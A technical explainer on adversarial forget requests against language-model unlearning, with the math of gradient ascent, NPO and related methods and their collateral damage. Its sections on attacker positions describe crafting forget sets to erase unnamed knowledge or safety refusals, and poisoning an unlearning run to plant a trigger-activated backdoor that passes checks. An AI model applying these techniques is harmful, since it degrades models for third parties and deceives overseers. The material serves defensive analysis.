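# Adversarial forget requests against language model unlearning

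## How a language model is made to forget, and who supplies the forget set

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. For large language models, most of the demand for unlearning comes from memorization. The models are trained on huge amounts of web text and can later reproduce pieces of it, including private details and copyrighted passages. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people rights to demand deletion of their data, and authors and publishers also have reasons to want text removed. A forget request is a demand that a model provider remove named data or a named subject from a model.

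An adversarial forget request looks like an ordinary one, but its sender wants the model to lose something the request does not name. Unlearning methods tend to remove more than they are asked to. This side effect, called collateral forgetting, is any loss of knowledge or behavior that the request did not name and that retraining without the data would not have caused. An attacker who can influence what goes into the request can try to direct this loss at a person, a subject or a safety behavior.

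### An honest request

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that researchers would know exactly where a model had learned about these authors. One of them, Carmen Montenegro, is a novelist who writes mostly historical fiction. Suppose that she were real, that a commercial chatbot could answer questions about her books and her parents, and that she wanted it to stop.

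She can send the text she wants removed, or only her name. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and found that text requests are the most common, with a growing number of papers on removing everything about an entity such as a person or a book. Either way, the provider has to verify her identity and check that the request covers only her own data.

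The method also needs text to work on, called the forget set. If Montenegro sent passages, they become the forget set, but if she sent only a name, the provider has to write one. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed having the original model generate passages about the target. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*From Anchors to Supervision*, 2026) queried the model many times and kept the items that recurred in its answers, assuming that one-off mentions were noise. They turned these items into short questions and answers, and also wrote questions about the target's neighbors that the model should still answer correctly.

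The provider then updates the model with a short extra round of training. Maini and colleagues made five passes over the forget set. Most methods also use a retain set, which is text used to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities. Afterwards the provider's staff test whether the model still answers questions about Montenegro, and whether it does about as well as before on general benchmarks. If both results look fine, the new version replaces the old one for every user at once. Researchers assume some version of this pipeline, though commercial services may use a different one.

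### Why providers do not simply retrain

The best way to unlearn, in principle, is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). The new model carries no trace of the forget set, but it keeps everything that the remaining text supports. If asked what genre Montenegro writes in, a retrained model might decline to answer or might guess, and some of the time it would guess historical fiction.

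Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that common methods replace the behavior of a model retrained without the forget set with a hand-picked target, such as a refusal or a very low probability for the old answer. The two match exactly only in special cases. If the retained data alone would give some group of answers a probability of $\rho$, and unlearning forces that probability down to $\alpha$ or less, the unlearned model differs from the retrained one by at least $\rho - \alpha$ in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models assign to any group of answers. For example, if the retained data would give those answers a probability of 30% and the method lowers it to 5%, the distance is at least 25 percentage points, whatever the method does to other answers.

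Retraining is nevertheless impractical for routine requests. Each run is expensive, and the provider would have to find all the text to leave out in a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or word fragments). The model may have learned a single fact from many documents, and Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. A cheaper design splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that retraining can start from a version that was not trained on the data to be forgotten. But the provider has to set this up before training, and Qiu and colleagues note that it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

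So providers adjust the finished model and try to approximate the one that retraining would produce. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods through mid-2026, mainly gradient-based ones, which train the model further, and finds none equivalent to retraining.

### The general objective and six methods

Most approximate methods fit one template, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write as

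$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retained data, in practice the retain set. The forget loss is low when the model has lost the forget text, the retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The forget loss applies to all the text in the forget set, not only to facts about Montenegro, and Qiu and colleagues observe that such text usually contains a substantial share of tokens unrelated to the target. The retain loss directly protects only what the retain set samples, which is typically a very small part of the training data.

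Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of the training step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so that each update makes the forget text less likely. GA has no retain term, and it can ruin the model if left running. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) used GA to suppress harmful answers and pointed out that the forget text need not come from the model's training data. This helps a provider who cannot find the original documents, but it also helps an attacker, because GA runs on whatever text it is given.

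Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set by minimizing the loss $-L(\theta; D_f) + L(\theta; D_r)$. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example. Five passes over Montenegro's 20 questions would therefore use at most 100 of the 3,980 questions about the other 199 authors.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant of gradient ascent whose push weakens as the target text becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues define its loss as

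$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating the loss gives the GA step multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability gets about 2% of the push that GA would give it. As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns back into GA. NPO too can run with a retain loss alongside it.

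To teach a model to answer "I don't know", Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of 100 ways of declining, then use normal rather than reversed training on those pairs and the retain set. The resulting model matches one retrained without the forget set only where the retrained model would also decline. Cong and colleagues list over-refusal among the faults that unlearning with hand-picked targets can produce.

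Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a forget loss that pushes the states on forget text toward $c\,u$, a random direction $u$ scaled by a number $c$, and a retain loss that keeps the states on retain text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used methods and shows that its objective collapses the states for all forget text toward a single point. RMU grew out of the work behind the WMDP test bed. One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls its method CUT and replaces the random direction with the difference between the model's states when a prompt describes it as a novice and when a prompt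 describes it as an expert.

Task-vector subtraction edits the parameters by arithmetic. To remove Montenegro, the provider would train a copy of the model further on text about her, subtract the original parameters from the copy's to get a task vector $\tau$, and then set $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$, with $\lambda$ now a scaling factor. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tried this on GPT-2 Large with a vector built from toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. GA cut toxic outputs to zero in the same test but raised perplexity above ten billion. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that parameter space is highly nonlinear, so combining vectors can produce unexpected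 behavior.

### Four test beds

Researchers compare these methods on a few shared benchmarks. TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto test bed, trains a model on 200 fictitious authors and then has it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. RWKU targets 200 real, very famous people and supplies only their names, with no forget set or retain set. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) summarizes MUSE as requiring a model to unlearn either news articles or a book series. For the news articles, *MUSE* (2024) uses GPT-4 to write questions that should not be answerable from common knowledge alone. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version by Li, Pan and colleagues has 4,157 questions, and the public release that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes has 3,668.

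TOFU's fictional authors appear only in a small batch of extra training, so researchers can train the ideal model, one that never saw the forget set, and compare the unlearned model against it. A provider never has this advantage. WMDP's strength is its realistic target, a whole field of knowledge without clear boundaries. In current use, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set is papers and documents on the hazardous subjects, the retain set is Wikipedia text, and researchers check for side effects with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

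### Three positions for an attacker

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) sorts the outside participants in an unlearning service into those who contribute training data, those who submit forget requests and those who use the model. One attacker can hold several of these roles. For language models, the most important factor is how much of the forget set the attacker writes, which puts attackers in one of three positions.

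Outsiders have the most direct influence when they submit the text to be forgotten. An attacker who does this controls the forget set's wording, its length and what else it mentions. The provider still chooses the method, its settings and the retain set. It can also inspect the submission, confirm the sender's identity and check whether the text concerns the sender. Liu and colleagues add a membership check, which confirms that the submitted data was in the training set. This check is hard to apply strictly to language models because the provider may be unable to trace the original documents, and an honest sender may describe the unwanted information in new words. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider submitted forget sets inherently hard to audit, since a sender can include other people's data or hide a payload in harmless-looking text. They also raise a privacy problem for honest users, who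 must upload the material they want forgotten.

An outsider who may only name a subject controls much less, because the provider writes the forget set and the attacker cannot plant words in it. Li, Zhu and colleagues model this attacker as someone with a list $U$ of subjects eligible for removal and a target outside the request. The attacker picks from $U$ the subjects whose deletion would most damage the model's knowledge of the target. When the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can read the model's internals (white-box access) and look for overlap between subjects directly. An attacker who can only query the model (black-box access) has to estimate the overlap on another model of the same family.

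The provider can check whether each name is eligible, but every name in this attack is. Li, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the provider may not refuse a legitimate request. The most questionable assumption is the length of $U$, because a private person can normally ask for removal of only their own data. A lone attacker with one valid name therefore has almost nothing to choose from. The threat grows if a service accepts requests about brands, public figures or general subjects, or if one person can file requests through many accounts.

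The last position belongs to a party that runs the unlearning or supplies the model. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a malicious updater who takes a model with published weights, runs unlearning on it and releases the result as compliant with deletion demands. The updater controls the forget set, the loss and the parameters. By poisoning part of the forget set, the updater can produce a model that appears to have forgotten until the prompt contains a trigger, a word or phrase that switches on altered behavior. A supplier can also prepare a model before anyone else trains it or runs unlearning on it.

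In this case, the company that adopts the model has to check the unlearning. It can query the model and, if it has a copy of the original, compare the weights, but it can't reliably confirm what happened during the unlearning run. Maini and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Thudi and colleagues that in some scenarios nobody can audit unlearning, even with a record of the whole training trajectory.

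An attacker can also combine these positions. In one scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, a data contributor poisons the training set and adds other data that masks the poison, and a later forget request removes the masking data.

### Why standard verification misses harm elsewhere

Standard verification has two parts, a test on the named target and an average measure of utility. TOFU's version is among the more careful. On the target, it compares the probability the model assigns to wrong answers ("Montenegro's primary genre is romance") with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. It then tests statistically whether these ratios follow the same distribution as in a model that was never trained on the forget set. For utility, it takes the harmonic mean of nine scores, so that a single very bad score drags down the total. The scores come from applying three measures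 to three sets of questions, which cover the other fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. One of the measures is ROUGE-L recall, which runs from 0 to 1 and records how much of the reference answer appears, in order, in the model's answer.

A provider without a retrained model cannot run the statistical test. It can check that the model now fails questions about Montenegro and that its score on a general benchmark has barely changed. An attack on a third party can pass both checks, because neither includes a question about that party. In the threat model of Li, Zhu and colleagues, verification covers only the names in the forget request, so the unlearning appears to have succeeded. Users may not notice the damage either, because the model often still answers fluently but wrongly.

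An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. When Li, Pan and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but within MMLU the scores for virology and computer security dropped sharply, and the model lost harmless introductory material. In an exam that averages fifty equally weighted subjects, losing 40 points in one subject lowers the average by only 0.8 points.

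The result also depends on how closely the test questions relate to the target. When Maini and colleagues used GD to remove 5% of the fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE scores dropped sharply on questions about the remaining fictitious authors and less on questions about real authors. Scores on world facts stayed nearly flat, so a provider that tested only those would have seen almost no damage.

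RWKU narrows the gap with 11,379 questions about the targets' neighbors, found through links on each target's Wikipedia page. These questions can detect damage to the model's knowledge of people and subjects visibly connected to the target. They offer little protection if Li, Zhu and colleagues are right that the damage can reach subjects with no obvious relation to the request, because no list of neighbors would cover those subjects.

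Some harm affects a model's behavior rather than its knowledge. A multiple-choice exam contains no harmful instructions, so it cannot show whether a model has lost its trained tendency to refuse them. If a model has been tampered with so that a trigger phrase changes its behavior, a test without that phrase shows only its normal behavior, however many questions it includes.

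## Why gradient ascent does not stop once the target is forgotten

Much of the collateral forgetting in ordinary unlearning comes from the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) keeps pushing down the probability of the forget text at nearly full strength long after the model has stopped producing it. The calculation for a single token shows why.

### The push on one token

At each position in a text, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the actual next token is $y$, the prediction loss is

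$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives the vector $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of this vector from the logits. GA adds it:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(p - e_y).$$

The target's logit falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other token's logit rises by $\eta$ times that token's own probability.

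Suppose a model has to continue "Carmen Montenegro writes mostly" and only three tokens are possible: "historical" with probability 0.7, "literary" with 0.2 and "science" with 0.1. The forget text continues with "historical", so $p - e_y = (-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$ and the push on the target is 0.3. Once the target's probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99. The size of the push is $1 - p_y$, so it grows as gradient ascent lowers $p_y$. Ordinary training contains the same factor but raises $p_y$, so its push shrinks as the model learns.

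The table follows the example with a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the whole process fit into six steps.

| GA steps taken | "historical" (target) | "literary" | "science" | Next push on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.997 |

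A retrained model would still guess historical fiction with a probability of perhaps 0.25. GA passes that point at about the third step, and nothing in the loss indicates that it has. The loss also has no upper bound, so GA has no maximum to reach. The loss is 0.36 when the target's probability is 0.7, 4.6 at 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million. By the end of the table, each step adds almost 2 to the loss, although no user would notice the difference between a probability of 0.3% and one of 0.001%.

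A real model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so it cannot adjust them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues find that, for a linear classifier, the gradient on an already forgotten example stays about as large as the example's input vector. Each step therefore moves the parameters by a roughly constant amount, however little remains to forget. The model also uses those parameters to answer other questions, so continuing gradient ascent on an author it has already forgotten can damage its knowledge of another.

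### Where the probability goes

Probabilities must sum to one, so other tokens gain whatever probability the target loses. In the example, "literary" gains nearly all of it. "Science" rises at first, then falls below its starting probability.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for logistic regression that a negative gradient on one label always lowers that label's probability and always raises that of the most probable other label. They also describe how likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and how the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the target is improbable.

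The update rule explains why an improbable target makes things worse. To first order, a small step changes the log-probability of a non-target token $j$ by

$$\eta\,\Big(p_j + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

While the target token is likely, gradient ascent raises the probability of every alternative. Once the target is rare and one alternative dominates, only the dominant one gains. Suppose that, in a three-token vocabulary, the target's probability has fallen to 0.01 and the other two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29. One more step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the target's probability by less than one percentage point, but it shifts more than seven points to the dominant token from the weaker alternative, which nobody asked the model to suppress.

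*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which the target's lost probability is spread over the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. "Literary" would then end at 0.2/0.3, or 67%, and "science" at 33%. This assumes that the gaps between the non-target logits stay fixed, but the GA update widens them. The first step alone adds 0.2 to the logit for "literary" and 0.1 to the logit for "science". On both accounts, a near-synonym can replace the target, in which case the model still states the fact in a different word.

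Ren and Sutherland tested their prediction on small models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer and lower that of a rejected one. Almost every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred one. The probability had moved to the model's own top choices. Within eight epochs, the log-likelihood of the sequence made by picking the most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63. They suggest that such sharpening makes a model repeat phrases. DPO is not unlearning, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists unlearning among the procedures that use negative gradients and notes that reversing the gradient's sign removes the convergence guarantees of ordinary descent.

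*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from unlearning. It used GA and negative preference optimization (NPO) to try to remove 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama 3.2 1B, after sampling many answers from the original model and sorting them by likelihood. Both methods at first raised the probability of the likeliest alternative answers, which were mostly paraphrases of the text to be forgotten. Under NPO, that probability stayed high. When asked which language one author usually writes in, the NPO model no longer gave its old sentence, but it still answered that she writes mainly in English. The answer's ROUGE-L score was only 0.20, so an automatic check would have counted this as forgetting.

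Under GA, answers to the paraphrases soon collapsed too. When asked about the professions of an author's parents, the GA model repeated "always" over and over. Its scores for remembering the answer were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting. Squeezing alone does not fully explain this output, since "always" is unlikely to have been the second most probable answer to a question about professions. A more likely explanation is that GA kept changing shared parameters until the model could no longer build sentences. GA acts on every token of the forget text, including the articles, verbs and punctuation that all fluent answers need.

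Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their runs on Llama-2-7B, GA quickly reduced the model's general utility to zero, while the model's resemblance to a retrained one rose briefly and then fell. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the best stopping point was the sixth gradient step. A provider could in principle stop there, but Zhang and colleagues found that the best step varied between cases without a clear pattern, and they could identify it only by comparison with a retrained model.

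*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) agrees that squeezing describes a single update, or negative training on its own, but notes that it may not describe a whole run in which the loss also includes a term for ordinary training on other text.

### How NPO weakens the push

The weight by which NPO scales each GA step follows from its loss. Write $r = p/p_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio between the answer's current and original probability. The loss on one answer is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\log p$ is

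$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta\, r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta} = \frac{2\,p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}^\beta}.$$

The corresponding derivative of the GA objective is 1, so this fraction is the weight. For the single-token answer "historical", with $\beta = 1$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.7$, the pushes compare as follows.

| Target's probability | GA push | NPO weight | NPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
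| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

At a probability of 0.01, NPO has nearly stopped, but it never stops completely because the weight reaches zero only when the probability does. The loss now has a lower bound, but that bound is still at a probability of zero, not at the 0.25 that retraining might give.

For a multi-token answer, $p$ is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes only 20% less likely, the whole answer falls to about 1.2% of its original probability, and the weight on every token drops to about 0.023. NPO can therefore slow down while each token is still quite likely, which may partly explain why paraphrases survive it.

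Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ with GA, but only like $\log t$ with NPO. The three-token example shows where the logarithm comes from. When $p$ is small and $\beta = 1$, the NPO push is about $2p/p_{\text{ref}}$, so it shrinks in proportion to the probability it is reducing. Taking ten times as many steps therefore reduces the target's probability to roughly a tenth, whereas GA cuts it by a constant factor at every step.

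The theorem covers binary logistic regression trained with plain gradient descent and no retain loss. It assumes that there are at most as many forget examples as input dimensions, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues ran their language-model experiments with AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes and so partly cancels any shrinking of the gradient. In a short run, the average still includes the large early gradients, so most of the slowdown probably remains.

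In those experiments, models collapsed more slowly under NPO than under GA. NPO with a retain loss was the only method that forgot 10% of the authors well enough to pass the statistical comparison with a retrained model while keeping most of the model's utility. But models can still collapse under NPO. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues found in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that NPO's utility score on TOFU fell from 0.76 to 0.11 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. When they restricted NPO to the words that carried the private facts, utility still fell by 74%, and the model still got worse at predicting the ordinary words around those facts.

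Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to the softmax. A method that only lowers a token's probability can do so by raising the logits of other tokens, which distorts the rest of the distribution. The same thing happens under GA in the three-token example, where the target's logit falls by 3.9 over six steps while the logit of "literary" rises by 3.1.

### What a retain loss repairs

*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a retain loss helps when a model must forget a real, famous person. The retain data consisted of questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's, plus general instructions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Retain quality combines scores on held-out examples of both kinds. The average covers eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

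| | Retain quality | Average of eight benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.2 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 37.5 | 36.3 |
| GA with retain loss | 45.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 46.6 | 62.8 | 62.5 |

Without a retain loss, NPO did little better than GA. With one, both methods recovered most of what they had lost, even on exams that only loosely resemble the retain data. The retain loss therefore does more than protect the exact sentences in the retain set, and much of what it restores is probably general fluency. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a moderate retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. They explain this with a similar conjecture, that the retain loss preserves sentence templates while the forget loss changes the facts in them. At higher retain weights, forgetting got worse again.

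The repair is incomplete, however. In Choi and colleagues' runs, MMLU scores stayed five to eight points below the original model's. Li, Wang and colleagues found that gradient difference (GD), which is GA with a retain loss, removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B but cut its MMLU accuracy from 58% to 43%. On TOFU, larger requests did more damage. GD lowered Llama 3.1 8B's utility from 0.74 to 0.70 when it removed 1% of the authors, and from 0.73 to 0.55 when it removed 10%.

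Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the GA term tends to dominate GD's updates. The formula for the push suggests why. The GA term pushes at nearly full strength throughout the later part of the run. On retained text the push is also $1 - p$, but in the helpful direction, and it is close to zero while the model predicts that text well. The retain loss therefore does little until some damage has occurred, and even then it protects only what the retain set samples.

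Adding a retain loss does not give the objective a lower bound either. The retain loss can't go below zero, but the GA term can fall without limit, so the sum can keep falling as long as the model can make the forget text less likely without raising the retain loss much. GD also collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Whether ascent can undo training

GA does not strictly run training backwards, although researchers often justify it that way. Training computed its gradients at parameter values that the finished model no longer has, whereas GA starts from the final values. Shankar and colleagues conclude that ascent starts a new path through parameter space and leaves much of the underlying representation in place. That path could still lead close to the retrained model, and two theoretical papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

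Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single GA step of the right size can nearly reproduce retraining. In the linear case, the weights of a fully trained classifier are close to a weighted sum of its training examples,

$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i = \pm 1$ its label and $\lambda_i$ its weight in the solution. The gradient on example $l$ points along $y_l x_l$, so a step of the right length subtracts exactly the term $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and leaves the others alone. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, the subtraction barely changes predictions on the remaining data. A similar result holds for networks with two layers.

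Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping rule, so the step size has to limit how far it changes the model. In a test with ten data points, Melamed and colleagues found that a step size far from the correct one made the result worse. Forgetting several examples at once requires a suitable coefficient for each, and a provider has no practical way to compute these for a language model.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) studies what happens when the forget and retain data overlap. In the simplest case of its logistic regression model, every training example supports the same conclusion, so retraining without some of them produces a model identical to the original. A method that subtracts the average forget loss from the average retain loss is then subtracting two equal quantities. They cancel, leaving only the penalty on large weights, which pulls the learned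 weight to zero. Every step moves the model away from the retrained one, so even stopping early gives a worse result than leaving the original model unchanged. The paper shows that the same thing happens over a range of less extreme overlaps.

Later training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. In another example, four training points share the same location, and the request is to forget two of them. Retraining without those two would leave the other two in place. But gradient ascent on the two forgotten points cancels out descent on the two retained points, as if all four had been removed, and the model settles on a boundary that misclassifies the retained points. That boundary is a local optimum, so further training can leave the model stuck there.

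If a forget set is drawn at random, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on any other unseen data. For a set of 1,000 examples, the chance that the model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by more than five percentage points is at most 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy has therefore moved the model away from what retraining would produce, even if the forgetting looks thorough.

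The experiments used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings of GA, with or without descent on the retain set, either barely changed the model or broke it. Unlearning partly succeeded on one forget set, but forgetting 0.2% of the data there took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

The two papers are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about overlap. Melamed and colleagues assume almost none, while Mavrothalassitis and colleagues include it in their setup. Language seems much closer to the overlapping case. A passage about Montenegro shares its grammar, most of its words and many of its facts with text about other novelists. A sender who writes the forget set can also increase the overlap at will.

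Neither paper proves anything about a large language model. Melamed and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem and assume that training has come close to an optimum that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove their negative theorems for logistic regression with an exponential loss, and their example of damage that later training cannot repair has only two parameters. Ren and Sutherland's analysis is the closest in form to language models, but it follows one update at a time and assumes that one text's influence on another stays fairly stable during training. A long GA run that ends in gibberish probably violates that assumption.

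## Which other knowledge the update reaches

Gradient ascent (GA) harms some other text more than the rest. For a single small step, the effect on any other data depends on how closely the gradient of the loss on that data aligns with the gradient of the loss on the forget data.

### The inner-product rule

Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient on some other data $D$, such as questions about another novelist or a chemistry exam. A GA step moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. If the step is small, the loss on $D$ changes in proportion to its slope along that move:

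$$L_D(\theta + \eta g_F) - L_D(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step raises the loss on $D$ too, and the model gets worse at $D$. If it is near zero, the step barely changes the loss on $D$, either because the two texts depend on different parameters or because helpful and harmful changes cancel. If it is negative, the model gets better at $D$ while it forgets the other text.

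The model's last layer shows where the sign comes from. That layer turns an internal state $h$ into logits by multiplying it by a weight matrix. For two single-token examples, its share of the inner product is

$$\langle h, h'\rangle \cdot \langle p - e_y,\; p' - e_{y'}\rangle.$$

The first factor measures how similar the two internal states are, and the second measures whether the two examples push the logits the same way. In the earlier example, where "Carmen Montenegro writes mostly" continues with "historical", the vector $p - e_y$ was $(-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities for a second novelist, who also writes historical fiction. The second factor is then 0.14, so if the states are similar, forgetting Montenegro's genre makes the model worse at predicting the other novelist's. For a third novelist, who writes literary fiction and whose probabilities are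 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the second factor is −0.11. If the states are similar, the same step makes the model slightly better at predicting this novelist's genre, because it moves probability from "historical" to "literary".

Under gradient difference (GD), the change in loss becomes $\eta\,(\langle g_F, g_D\rangle - \langle g_R, g_D\rangle)$, where $g_R$ is the gradient on the retain set. The retain set protects $D$ only to the extent that $g_R$ and $g_D$ point in the same direction.

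Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use the rule to predict the sign and relative order of effects in language models. They recompute it at every step because it does not describe a whole run. One reason is that a well-learned fact has almost no gradient, so the rule predicts that the next step will hardly change it, however close it is to the forget set.

### Forgetting one point in linear regression

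Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, follow a whole GA run in a model simple enough to solve. Linear regression predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input $x$, with loss $\tfrac12 (x^\top\theta - y)^2$. (They leave out the ½, which doubles $\eta$ in the formulas below.) On the point to delete, the gradient is the prediction error $r_f$ times the input $x_f$, so each ascent step adds $\eta\, r_f x_f$ to the parameters. The prediction for another input $x_q$ then moves by

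$$\eta\, r_f\, \langle x_q, x_f\rangle.$$

For the deleted point itself, the inner product is $\|x_f\|^2$, so each step multiplies its error by $1 + \eta\|x_f\|^2$. If $\eta\|x_f\|^2 = 0.1$, the error grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times its original size after 50 steps. Adding up the movements over $T$ steps gives a total shift at $x_q$ of

$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\Big(\big(1+\eta\|x_f\|^2\big)^T - 1\Big)\, r_f,$$

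where $r_f$ is now the error before unlearning.

Suppose that this error was 0.01 and that all inputs have length one. After 50 steps, the deleted point's error is 1.17. The prediction for an input with similarity 0.9 to the deleted one has moved by 1.05, and the prediction for an input with similarity 0.1 has moved by 0.12. The first squared change is 81 times the second, since $0.9^2/0.1^2 = 81$. The prediction for an input at right angles to the deleted one does not move. For an input with similarity −0.9, the prediction moves by 1.05 in the opposite direction.

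Dolgova and Stich compare a model unlearned by gradient ascent (GA) with one retrained without the deleted point $x_f$. They prove that the GA model's expected extra squared loss at a retained point $x_q$ equals $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$ times a quantity that does not depend on $x_q$, plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. They assume a single deleted point, normally distributed inputs and noise, and more examples than dimensions. Retraining without one point out of many barely changes the model, so nearly all of the gap comes from GA. The near-orthogonal examples that Melamed and colleagues assumed are the special case in which all these inner products are close to zero.

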